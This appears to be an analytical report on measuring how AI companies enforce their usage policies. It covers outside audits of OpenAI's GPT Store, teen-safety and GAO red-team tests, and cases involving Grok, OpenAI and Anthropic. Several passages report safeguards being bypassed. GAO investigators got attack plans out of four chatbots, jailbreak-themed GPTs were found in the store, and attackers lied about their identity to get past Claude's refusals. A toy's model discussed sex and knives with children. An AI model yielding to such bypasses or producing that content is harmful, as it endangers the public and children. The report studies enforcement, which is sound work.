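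Random sampling works well for common violations such as spam but badly for rare ones. A sample of 100,000 conversations might not contain any attempts to build a biological weapon. To measure rare violations, reviewers could sample more heavily from conversations that classifiers score as suspicious, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. They would still need to read some conversations with low scores to find violations the classifiers miss.

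People would also have to read private chats, which would intrude on users' privacy. Partnership on AI finds that companies hosting their own services can track how people use models without compromising privacy. That finding concerns broad patterns of use, and deciding whether a particular chat broke a rule may require reading it. A company could limit the intrusion by removing names and letting only a small team see the text. It would also have to let someone outside the company draw the sample.

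## Testing enforcement from outside

Outsiders can sometimes count the violations a company missed, which the company's own figures can't show. Researchers can search an app store for products that break its rules, or open an account with a chatbot and ask for something its usage policy forbids. In the best of these tests, researchers choose cases by a fixed procedure, which avoids the bias in publicised cases.

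### How to run a test

A tester first chooses a rule that an outsider can apply. A store's ban on tools for writing malware is a good choice because sellers tend to describe what their tools do. A ban on tracking people without their consent is hard to apply because the listing doesn't show whether they consented. The tester also saves a copy of the policy, since the company may reword the rule before the test ends.

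Next, the tester draws a sample, ideally at random from a complete list. Many platforms publish no such list, so testers usually search for a large number of words and miss whatever those words don't find. Two people should label each item separately, without knowing whether the company has acted on it, and record how often they disagree. The tester waits to see what the company removes, reports the remaining violations, and checks again after a set time. Most removals after the report are prompted enforcement, while earlier ones appear unprompted, although somebody else may have complained.

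The miss rate is the share of violations that the company didn't act on. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted items that it acted against anyway. Suppose a tester records 200 new listings in an app store on the day they appear, and reviewers decide that 40 of them break a rule. A month later the results are:

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 10 | 30 | 40 |
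| Permitted | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The miss rate is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The false-alarm rate is only 8 ÷ 160 = 5%, but 8 of the 18 removals (44%) were mistakes because the store has four times as many permitted listings as forbidden ones.

The tester has to record the listings when they first appear. Someone who started a month later would find 30 violations among the 182 remaining listings but could not tell how many others the store had already removed.

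To test whether reporting makes a difference, the tester can report 15 of the 30 missed violations, chosen at random, and hold the other 15 back for two weeks. If 12 of the reported listings disappear and only one of the others does, the store can recognise these violations but wasn't finding most of them by itself. Holding reports back leaves harmful products on sale, which may be tolerable for spam but is indefensible for child abuse material. Testers should also keep their search terms private, because a company can clean up whatever outsiders are likely to search for, as Meta has done with ads.

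Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of error in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*. Facebook required advertisers to declare their political ads and tried to detect the ones they didn't declare. The researchers analysed 4.2 million political and 29.6 million non-political ads from 215,030 advertisers. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more ads than it detected, or 161 for every 100 it flagged. Even if all 100 flags had been right, Facebook would have missed 161 of 261 undeclared political ads, or 62%.

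The true rate was higher because many of the flags were wrong. In the United States, 55% of the ads that Facebook flagged as political weren't. This figure, like the 44% in the example, is the share of flags that were mistaken. The false-alarm rate was far lower because Facebook left nearly all non-political ads alone. Advertisers also kept running undeclared political ads in the United States during Facebook's temporary ban on political ads there. The audit is too old to show how Meta enforces its rules now, but it shows that a platform can miss most violations and still wrongly flag many ads.

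### What OpenAI left in its store

The largest outside test of an AI company's enforcement concerns GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT. Anyone can build one by adding instructions, files or connections to other services, and publish it in OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024. OpenAI uses software, human reviewers and user reports to look for GPTs that break its rules.

*GPTRACKER*, a 2025 security conference paper by Shen, Shen and colleagues, searched the store for the 10,000 most common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. When a GPT dropped out of the search results, the researchers visited its address to see whether it still existed.

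GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening prompts, and scored how likely the GPT was to break OpenAI's rules in each of 11 areas. The researchers had tested the model on 459 GPTs they had labelled by hand. At the cutoff they chose, it caught 83% of the violations in that set, and 74% of its flags were correct.

These error rates are too high to go without human checks. Violations are rare in the store, and a false-alarm rate of only 1% would wrongly flag about 7,500 GPTs. Two of the researchers therefore read all 3,166 GPTs above the cutoff. They agreed 86% of the time and counted a GPT as misused only if both judged that it was. This left 2,051 misused GPTs, about 0.27% of those collected, from 1,634 builders.

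The true number may be much larger. The 459 test cases all had middling or high scores, so the 83% doesn't cover violations that the model scored as harmless. The researchers checked 120 random GPTs from below the cutoff and found no violations, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5% (3 ÷ 120), or nearly 19,000 GPTs. They did find four more violations when they searched the low-scoring group for the word "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safety limits.

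On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues reported the 1,804 misused GPTs they had found by then. By 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and more disappeared in the following weeks. The researchers don't say how many misused GPTs OpenAI removed before the report, only that removals had been steady and that the September spike was the largest they saw. Builders can also withdraw their own GPTs, but it's very unlikely that the builders of all 1,316 happened to do so in the same two weeks.

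OpenAI had already been enforcing its rules to some extent. The researchers found five builders who re-created misused GPTs after OpenAI had removed the originals. One original with "jailbroken" in its name lasted about two months. Within days, its builder put up a replacement without that word in the name.

So most of the removals in September were prompted enforcement, and they suggest that OpenAI agreed with the researchers about what broke its rules. The effort required is a poor explanation for why OpenAI hadn't acted earlier. One of OpenAI's own small models did the study's first pass, and one person could read all 3,166 listings in about 53 hours at a minute each. These were also the easiest violations to find, since the study counted only GPTs whose public text revealed the violation. The most popular one, which rewrote AI text to get past AI detectors, had 300,000 interactions and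 ranked 18th in the store's writing category.

A charitable explanation is that OpenAI had more serious things to deal with. Much of what the researchers found was fairly mild. Many of the 544 GPTs in the fraud group disguised AI writing, and the 338 in the economic harm group were largely about betting. OpenAI may also have blocked many worse GPTs before they reached the store, and the researchers couldn't have seen those. So although the study found more than a thousand misses, it can't be used to calculate OpenAI's miss rate.

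Some of the GPTs didn't do what they advertised. The researchers sent the suggested prompts to 1,314 of the misused GPTs, producing 4,579 conversations. Among GPTs that used no tools, those in the illegal activity group answered 77% of the prompts, but those in the hate speech group answered only 46%. OpenAI's model was therefore blocking some of the misuse that the company's store review had let through.

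Other GPTs hid their purpose. The researchers checked the web addresses attached to GPTs with a service that combines results from more than 90 security companies, and counted an address as malicious if at least four companies flagged it. They found 50 malicious addresses on 446 GPTs, most of them linked to phishing or malware. An automatic scan of the links would have caught these addresses, which a reviewer reading only the descriptions would have missed.

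On 12 November the researchers reported another 247 misused GPTs. This is only weak evidence that the September clean-up was a one-off. The second search should have found fewer if OpenAI had fixed its review process after the first report, but some of the 247 may have been old GPTs that the first search overlooked.

### When the labels are uncertain

Sixteen months after that clean-up, a different team found a much higher rate of violations in one part of the store. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, searched for 171 medical terms in January 2026 and found 6,233 medical GPTs. They examined 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, the 250 with the fewest, and 250 chosen at random from the middle. An automated system used each GPT's name, description, suggested prompts and policy statements to score it against OpenAI's usage policies.

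Scores above 0.45 counted as violations. By that standard, 54.3% of the most popular GPTs broke the rules, along with 48.0% of the middle group and 33.6% of the least popular. The rate for the whole sample was 49.8%. Popular GPTs are heavily over-represented in the sample, but this barely affects the overall rate. If the middle 250 are typical of the 4,983 GPTs between the top and bottom groups, the rate for all 6,233 is 48.4%.

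The figures of 0.27% in 2024 and 49.8% in 2026 don't show that violations rose, because the two studies covered different topics and counted violations differently. Shen and colleagues left out health advice because they found OpenAI's rules on it unclear, and they counted only cases on which two people agreed. Ogundoyin and colleagues studied only medical GPTs and set their cutoff with K-means clustering, which groups similar numbers together and will find a dividing line in almost any set of scores, even if every GPT complies with the rules. The 49.8% therefore means that about half of their sample fell into the higher-scoring group, and OpenAI's reviewers might draw the line somewhere else.

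A tester's labels have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of their own. If *s* is the share of items labelled as violations, *m* the labeller's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

true share of violations = (*s* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*)

If the automated scoring missed 10% of violations and wrongly flagged 30% of compliant GPTs, the true share of violations would be (0.498 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 33%. These error rates are invented, but they show how much the 49.8% figure depends on the labelling. Even 33% would mean that many medical products were left up despite breaking the rules.

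The study also found that 170 of the 6,233 medical GPTs could exchange data with outside services, and 97 of those had no accessible privacy policy. This result needs less judgement, since OpenAI could check for a missing or broken link automatically.

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested how custom GPTs behave, not how their builders describe them. The study covered 782 GPTs that served as romantic companions, cybersecurity tools or academic helpers. Software sent each one forbidden requests suited to its subject, and a language model judged the answers. The model's judgments closely matched human labels, with an F1 score of 0.975 out of 1. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The study found signs of non-compliance in 58.7% of the GPTs.

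Most of this behaviour came from the underlying OpenAI model, not from anything the builders had added. Removing those GPTs would achieve little, because users could get much the same answers from ordinary ChatGPT. The 58.7% therefore mostly reflects how OpenAI trained its model, and only partly how it polices its store. Ogundoyin and colleagues also point out that the test used single prompts, so it wouldn't detect violations that emerge over a longer conversation.

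### Testing chatbots with forbidden requests

Testers who write their own requests know which ones break the rules, so they avoid most of the labelling problem. Two American organisations published such tests in late 2026.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens, a version that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 with a promise to notify parents about dangerous chats. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes two rounds of testing. The first ran from 13 July to 17 August, before the launch, and used paid accounts, some for supposed 13-year-olds with a linked parent account and others for supposed 17-year-olds without one. The second began on 25 August, a week after the launch.

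Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The assessment reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But testers set off no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts. Some protections got worse after the launch. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it.

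The two alerts in the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) presumably came from accounts other than the dozen or so new ones. A fair miss rate would be based on the conversations that should have led to an alert under OpenAI's own description of the feature, not on all 450 prompts, because one alert could cover a whole conversation and some prompts may not have called for one.

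OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's results, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the accounts' parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The objection is reasonable, and Common Sense Media could settle it by repeating the test on accounts that had been linked for a month. But if OpenAI is right, the alerts don't work for some time after accounts are linked, and parents may believe they do. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, but that gives it a reason to go easy on them, so it doesn't make a harsh verdict less believable.

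The other tester was the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests in spring 2026 of the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform produced information that could help someone carry out an attack in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

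Every platform's safeguards activated at some point, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. GAO identifies the platforms only by letter, so readers cannot use its results to rank the companies.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the test once on each of four platforms. One success shows that a platform can fail but gives little evidence of how often it does. Even a platform that resisted 95% of such attempts would fail a single test one time in 20. If all four platforms were equally vulnerable, four successes in four attempts would make a success rate below about 47% unlikely. That rate would apply to skilled investigators who kept trying for hours, and most users would succeed less often.

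All four companies told GAO that they continually test and update their safeguards, use several layers of protection, and had made improvements since the spring. GAO's report came out on 18 November, about seven months after the tests, so its results may not describe the current products. The companies' replies don't show that the improvements worked or that GAO's findings led to them. Repeating the same tests would show only whether the improvements worked.

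Neither organisation's published results include a false-alarm rate. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on GAO's test but be useless. A better test would mix in harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, such as a novelist's question about a bombing or a teenager's question about a friend's eating disorder, and count how many of the harmless ones the chatbot refused.

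### Why a failed refusal isn't a failed ban

Tests like GAO's mainly measure refusals, which are only the first stage of enforcement. A tester who gets a forbidden answer and logs out won't see whether the company later reviews the conversation and closes the account.

GAO reported some account suspensions, but its table combines them with refusals and deleted information in one row. Readers can't tell how many of the four platforms suspended an account, or whether they did so before or after giving out the dangerous information.

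A refusal doesn't show that the company would punish the user. If a chatbot refuses a hundred bomb-making requests from one person and the company never looks at the account, that person can keep rewording the request until something works. Closing accounts may do more to stop persistent users than refusing any particular prompt.

To test whether a company suspends accounts that break its rules, a tester could open 100 accounts, send forbidden requests from 50 and harmless ones from the other 50, and leave them all open for two months without telling the company. Suppose the company suspended 20 of the first group and one of the second. Its miss rate for accounts would be 60% and its false-alarm rate 2%. The harmless accounts also help rule out that the company was reacting to something else, such as 100 new accounts from the same office.

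Such a test would probably break the company's terms, and a convincing threat of violence could send the police after a researcher. Testers could ask the company's permission, but staff who knew which accounts belonged to testers might treat those accounts differently. A workable compromise is for a few senior people at the company to approve the test and keep it secret from the teams that review accounts. The company would have to cooperate, though, and companies with the weakest enforcement have the most reason to refuse.

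## Reconstructing who acted first in four cases

Testers rarely see what a company does to violators, so most of the evidence comes from cases that became public. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough known dates to show who found the violation, how long the company took to act, how widely the fix applied and whether it lasted. They aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often companies behave this way. In two cases people had already been hurt, in another a consumer group looked for faults, and the last is known only because the company chose to publish it.

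### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into X, the social network xAI owns. In late 2025, X users found that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short instruction and get back a picture of that person undressed or in a sexual pose. Some of the people pictured were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 such images of children. The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample of the images Grok posted over 11 days. That is about 2,000 a day, so even a week's delay in responding mattered.

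xAI already had rules against most of this. Its usage policy at the time forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" comes from a later version, and under the older wording xAI could have argued that a woman edited into a bikini wasn't pornography. British law applied to X as well. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case page of Britain's online safety regulator, sets out duties that have bound social networks since 17 March 2025. They must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse and child abuse material, and take it down swiftly once they know about it.

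But xAI had been loosening its product's restrictions. The image and video tool it released in July 2025 had a "spicy" mode without the usual protections on adult content (Duong, 2026, *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*). Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. A team that small could hardly have reviewed many cases by hand.

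The media and regulators had been reporting sexual deepfakes made with Grok since December 2025. X first responded publicly at the start of January, when it warned its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the statement, in which X threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. So X knew about the problem by then but was treating it as misconduct by users, although its parent company's software was producing the images and could have blocked the requests.

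Ofcom then contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, contacted X and xAI on 7 January (RPC, *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI*, 2026). On the day of Ofcom's deadline, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers.

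The limit probably reduced the number of images, since most people on X don't pay. It may also have deterred some offenders, because subscribers' payment details could identify them. But anyone willing to pay could still use the same function, and critics quoted in Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* called it "monetizing abuse". A company that thought the images broke its rules would have had no reason to keep selling the means to make them.

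Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images online, had already said Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. On 14 January the prime minister told Parliament that X was acting to comply fully with British law. X then announced it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block covered paying users too, but Crowell & Moring note that it applied only in places where such images are illegal.

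Based on the dates, this was prompted enforcement. Outsiders found the violations, and X changed the tool nine days after Ofcom's first contact and at least 14 days after the first reports. X may have known about the violations earlier, in which case it took longer to respond than these figures suggest. Its internal records should include when it first knew. Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) reports that the EU ordered X in January to keep all its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026.

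Part of the fix may have been compelled, although no regulator had ordered the block by 14 January and Ofcom hasn't yet decided whether the Online Safety Act required it. X blocked these edits only where they were illegal. xAI's usage policy had no exception for countries with weak laws, so enforcing it would have meant blocking them everywhere. This suggests that legal risk mattered more to X than the usage policy did.

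X similarly limited a change to its published rules by region. On 27 January it revised the page that explains its automated enforcement, adding material on protecting children and how to report breaches of the Online Safety Act. Duong found the change only in the British version.

### Whether the Grok fix lasted

The restrictions had gaps. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects hadn't consented. Because users had disclosed the lack of consent, Grok could have refused without any investigation.

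In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), xAI removed the links that WIRED had found. This was the second time xAI had acted after outside pressure, and its response was narrower than the first. Some of the images may have dated from before January, and hosting an old image is a different failure from generating a new one. But xAI had had five months to search its own servers for them before WIRED found them.

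In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok app and website. The Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other or find through a search. It generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the service has to check the user's age. Until 6 February, it was a crime in Britain to share an intimate image of somebody without consent, or threaten to, but not to create one. A company that restricts a tool only where the law requires it could therefore have left a large part of Grok unrestricted.

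The data protection investigation, which also opened on 3 February, doesn't have this limit. The ICO (2026) is examining both X and xAI, including Grok's design, its safeguards and how people's personal data was used to make the images.

### What the investigations have produced

By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had announced a decision on Grok. Ofcom's case had been open for nearly 11 months. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block the site in Britain.

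Ofcom has gathered evidence that no outside researcher could. It sent X legally binding requests for information within about a week of opening the case. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced what it called a behavioural audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices under its own control. Such a test, run soon after the January restrictions, would be the best evidence of whether they worked.

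On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that, under specific conditions, users who hadn't proved they were adults could still access some pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children without making a finding. The fault wasn't directly connected to Grok, and an age gate is easier to fix than an image model. Still, X can evidently act fast when a regulator that can fine it points to a particular defect.

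The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. It covers whether X properly assessed Grok's risks and whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed mentions Grok. One of them discusses child abuse material and classifies its spread as a "low risk item".

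The omission affects how we judge who acted first, because a company that never assesses a product has no document showing that it foresaw the harm. The first record that it knew will usually be an outside complaint. The EU's duty to assess risks in advance is meant to stop companies from claiming they didn't know, but it can't if platforms choose which of their products to assess.

### The EU ban on nudification

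Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also directly banned AI-generated child abuse material and AI-generated intimate content made without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

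The EU ban also covers general-purpose image tools, even though people use them for innocent pictures too. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against the banned material, such as abuse detection. The law therefore applies even when an image exists but nobody has shared it, a case British law did not cover in February. If xAI now blocks these images in France, the law requires it to, so the block is weak evidence of whether xAI cares about its own policy. A block in a country without such a law would be better evidence.

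The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions help while the EU is slow to enforce the ones it has. That doubt is fair, since the Commission has spent ten months on a case involving child abuse material, which is among the clearest kinds of illegal content. The new rule may still be easier to apply, because showing that a tool makes these images and lacks adequate safeguards is simpler than showing that a company misjudged a "systemic risk".

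### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

In February 2026 a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The main public source for OpenAI's actions is a 26 February letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O’Leary, 2026), so this account is the company's own.

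In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken the usage policy, and OpenAI closed the account the same month. The reviewers also considered whether the case warranted telling the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, and OpenAI told nobody.

The ban was clearly unprompted. OpenAI's software found the violation, its staff confirmed it, and no outsider had raised it. The letter doesn't give the dates of the flag, the review and the ban, so OpenAI could have taken anywhere from hours to about four weeks to respond. Judged only as enforcement of a usage policy, this was a good result. Without the shooting, the ban would only have been counted in a total that nobody outside the company could examine.

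However, the ban didn't keep the perpetrator off ChatGPT. They had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. The company found this account only after the perpetrator's name became public, and then gave it to the police. A name is far easier to search for than a pattern of behaviour under a new email address. O'Leary doesn't say when the user opened the second account or what they wrote there, so outsiders can't tell whether a better system would have given OpenAI another chance to notice the danger.

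Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and the letter followed two days later. OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, to direct users in distress to local services, and to get better at finding repeat offenders. It also promised to periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. No law or order required any of these promises, but O'Leary writes that the ministers requested the police contacts, so at least that promise was prompted.

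The changes to the referral rules are harder to classify. According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun revising them "several months ago" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the old approach, OpenAI looked for evidence of imminent and credible planning. The new criteria allow for dangerous users who never mention a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary writes that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer it to the police under the new criteria.

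If the revision began months before the letter, the shooting can't have caused it. But OpenAI was under other pressure at the time, including lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for suicides, so the revision may not have been unprompted. The letter is also vague about when each change was made. Some of the flexibility could date from the autumn of 2025 and some from the two weeks before the letter, and only OpenAI's internal versions of the rules would show which.

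The letter's claim about the June account leaves open whether OpenAI adopted the more flexible criteria before or after the shooting. If they were in force before it, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and it says this account would have qualified. It evidently didn't do so, or didn't get to this account in time. It may have thought reviewers' time was better spent on new cases. But a company that decides its threshold was too high has in effect decided that some of its past decisions were wrong, and it already has the evidence in those cases. If OpenAI adopted the criteria only after the shooting, this criticism doesn't apply, but OpenAI also loses most of the credit for having acted early.

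### The case for a high threshold

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many of them write about violence because they are angry, frightened, ill or working on a novel. Very few of them will hurt anyone, which is the main argument against concluding from Tumbler Ridge that OpenAI should report far more people.

Suppose a company has banned 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five of them belong to people who will go on to commit an attack. With a strict threshold, reviewers refer two of the five to the police and wrongly refer 0.2% of the others, or about 20 people. With a looser threshold, they refer four of the five and wrongly refer 5% of the others, or about 500 people. The looser threshold finds two more attackers but also refers about 480 more people who would not have committed an attack. These rates are invented, but any realistic ones would involve the same tradeoff.

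Whether that is worth it depends largely on what happens to the 480. If an officer makes a discreet phone call, most people would accept that to prevent two attacks. If armed police arrive at the home of a person in a mental health crisis, the referral could itself get someone killed. Over time, referrals would also discourage some people from telling chatbots things they would tell nobody else, because they would think a stranger might pass them on. A person who has stopped talking about violent thoughts isn't necessarily safer, and the company can no longer direct them to help.

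The best reply is that a referral needn't lead straight to a police visit. The police often know things a company doesn't, such as whether the person has a record of violence or access to guns, and they can discard a weak report after checking it. A company that waits for proof of a plan is trying to do the police's job with only a chat log. This argument is stronger when police forces have enough staff to check the reports they receive, since they can otherwise miss four good reports among 500 weak ones.

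OpenAI's old criteria for referring users to the police seem to have been too strict. They relied on users writing down something close to a plan, and there is no reason to think that dangerous people usually do. But nobody can judge the new criteria without knowing how many people OpenAI refers and how many of those turn out to be dangerous. O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government on transparency about referrals. Yearly counts, with the police's assessment of how many referrals were useful, would be enough to start with.

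### Anthropic's espionage case

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign that had used Claude to do most of the work of breaking into organisations' computers. By its account, the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It spent about ten days working out how large the operation was, banning accounts as it identified them, warning affected organisations and sharing what it knew with the authorities. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. It counted about 30 targets and said the attackers had got into a small number of them.

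On these facts, the enforcement was unprompted and fairly fast. Anthropic found the violation through its own monitoring and began banning accounts within days. It also notified victims, who can't repair a break-in they don't know about. It later said it had improved its classifiers and was working on ways to detect such operations earlier.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details that defenders normally publish so that others can check a claim and look for the same intruder. We therefore have only Anthropic's word for the date of detection and for its claim that no outsider had tipped it off. There is some reason to believe the company. It said it had told victims and government agencies, who could have contradicted it, and the story was unflattering because the attackers had got past Claude's refusals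 by lying about who they were.

A more important gap is the time before mid-September. Ten days may accurately measure how long Anthropic took to respond after it noticed the attacks, but may leave out weeks in which Claude was already helping the attackers. Some of the intrusions had already succeeded. For the victims, the relevant period ran from the first attack to the last ban.

OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. Some of these cases began with outside information, though a reader who saw only the total would probably assume that OpenAI discovered them all itself. In August 2024 OpenAI banned a group of accounts belonging to an Iranian influence operation, and acknowledged that its investigation had benefited from material Microsoft had published about the operation the week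 before. This enforcement was therefore prompted, though by a business partner, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the source.

Reports like these show that both companies employ people who look for serious misuse and act when they find it, sometimes without outside pressure. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and catching a foreign spy is better publicity than catching a paying customer who had broken the rules for a year.

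### FoloToy's talking bear

The toymaker FoloToy sold Kumma, a teddy bear that talked to children using an OpenAI model. On 13 November 2025 the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published its annual report on dangerous toys, which found that the bear would tell testers where to find knives and matches and would discuss sexual fetishes at length. OpenAI's usage policy forbids exposing minors to sexual content, and it applies to businesses that build on OpenAI's models as well as to ChatGPT users.

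Within days OpenAI said it had suspended the developer for violating its policies, and FoloToy took the bear off sale for a safety review. This is a clear case of prompted enforcement, because OpenAI acted after an outsider found the violation and published it. OpenAI deserves credit for acting quickly, but its speed also suggests that the violation wasn't hard to recognise. FoloToy had been selling the bear openly as a children's toy, and the toy's requests went through OpenAI's servers, where classifiers could have scanned them for sexual content.

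OpenAI may have had a reasonable excuse, since a single message from a toymaker's account might not show that a child is using the product. But OpenAI could have asked what the product was. It stopped requiring approval for new applications in 2022, so a company could put OpenAI's model in a children's toy without anyone at OpenAI having looked at the toy.

By suspending FoloToy, OpenAI also put the blame on its customer for words that OpenAI's model had produced. FoloToy chose to give the model to children and was responsible for testing what it would say to them, but OpenAI had trained the model. Suspending one developer did not change how the same model would behave in another company's toy.

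By the end of November FoloToy had put Kumma back on sale, after what it described as about a week of review, and its online settings page offered newer OpenAI models. OpenAI had apparently restored FoloToy's access within roughly two weeks. But a settings page is weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI, and FoloToy could have reached the models through a reseller, in which case the suspension had failed. If OpenAI did lift the suspension, that may have been the right decision, because a short suspension that makes a company fix its product can do more good than a permanent ban that sends it to a supplier with weaker filters. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI asked FoloToy to change and whether anyone checked the changes.

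### The four cases compared

| Case | Who found the violation | Time to act | Class | Scope of the fix | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's images | Outsiders, including the media and a charity | 9 days from Ofcom's contact, at least 14 from the first reports | Prompted, with the British part possibly compelled | Only places where the images are illegal | Poor: Reuters and WIRED both found gaps |
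| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI's software | Ban within the month of June 2025, police told about eight months later | Ban unprompted, report to the police prompted | One account, then new referral rules for all users | Poor: the user had a second account |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic, by its own account | Bans within about 10 days of detection | Unprompted | The campaign's accounts, then new classifiers | Unknown |
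| FoloToy | A consumer group | Days from the group's report | Prompted | One developer | Access apparently back in about two weeks |

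## Checking cases where enforcement is expensive

Suspending FoloToy probably cost OpenAI very little, and banning a free account can even save a company money. Spammers on free accounts use computing power without paying for it, so a company that cared nothing about its usage policy would still ban them. Cases where enforcing a rule means giving up revenue, a major customer or a product launch are a better test of a company's commitment to it.

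Suppose a committed company bans 99% of the spammers it catches and an indifferent one bans 95%. When they catch a large customer breaking the rules, the committed company cuts it off 60% of the time and the indifferent one 5%. If a company is initially equally likely to be either type, seeing it ban a spammer raises the probability that it is committed from 50% to only 51% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95)). Seeing it cut off a large customer instead raises the probability to 92% (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05)). These rates are invented, but a ban that costs a company little is always weak evidence of commitment if indifferent companies make such bans nearly as often. A million spam bans add little evidence beyond the first, because they can all come from one decision to run a spam filter.

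How expensive enforcement is depends on what the company expected to lose by it, minus what it expected to gain. Under heavy outside pressure, for example, a company may lose less by dropping a large customer than by keeping it. A company that keeps a rule-breaking customer has failed the test only if it knew, or could easily have found out, what the customer was doing.

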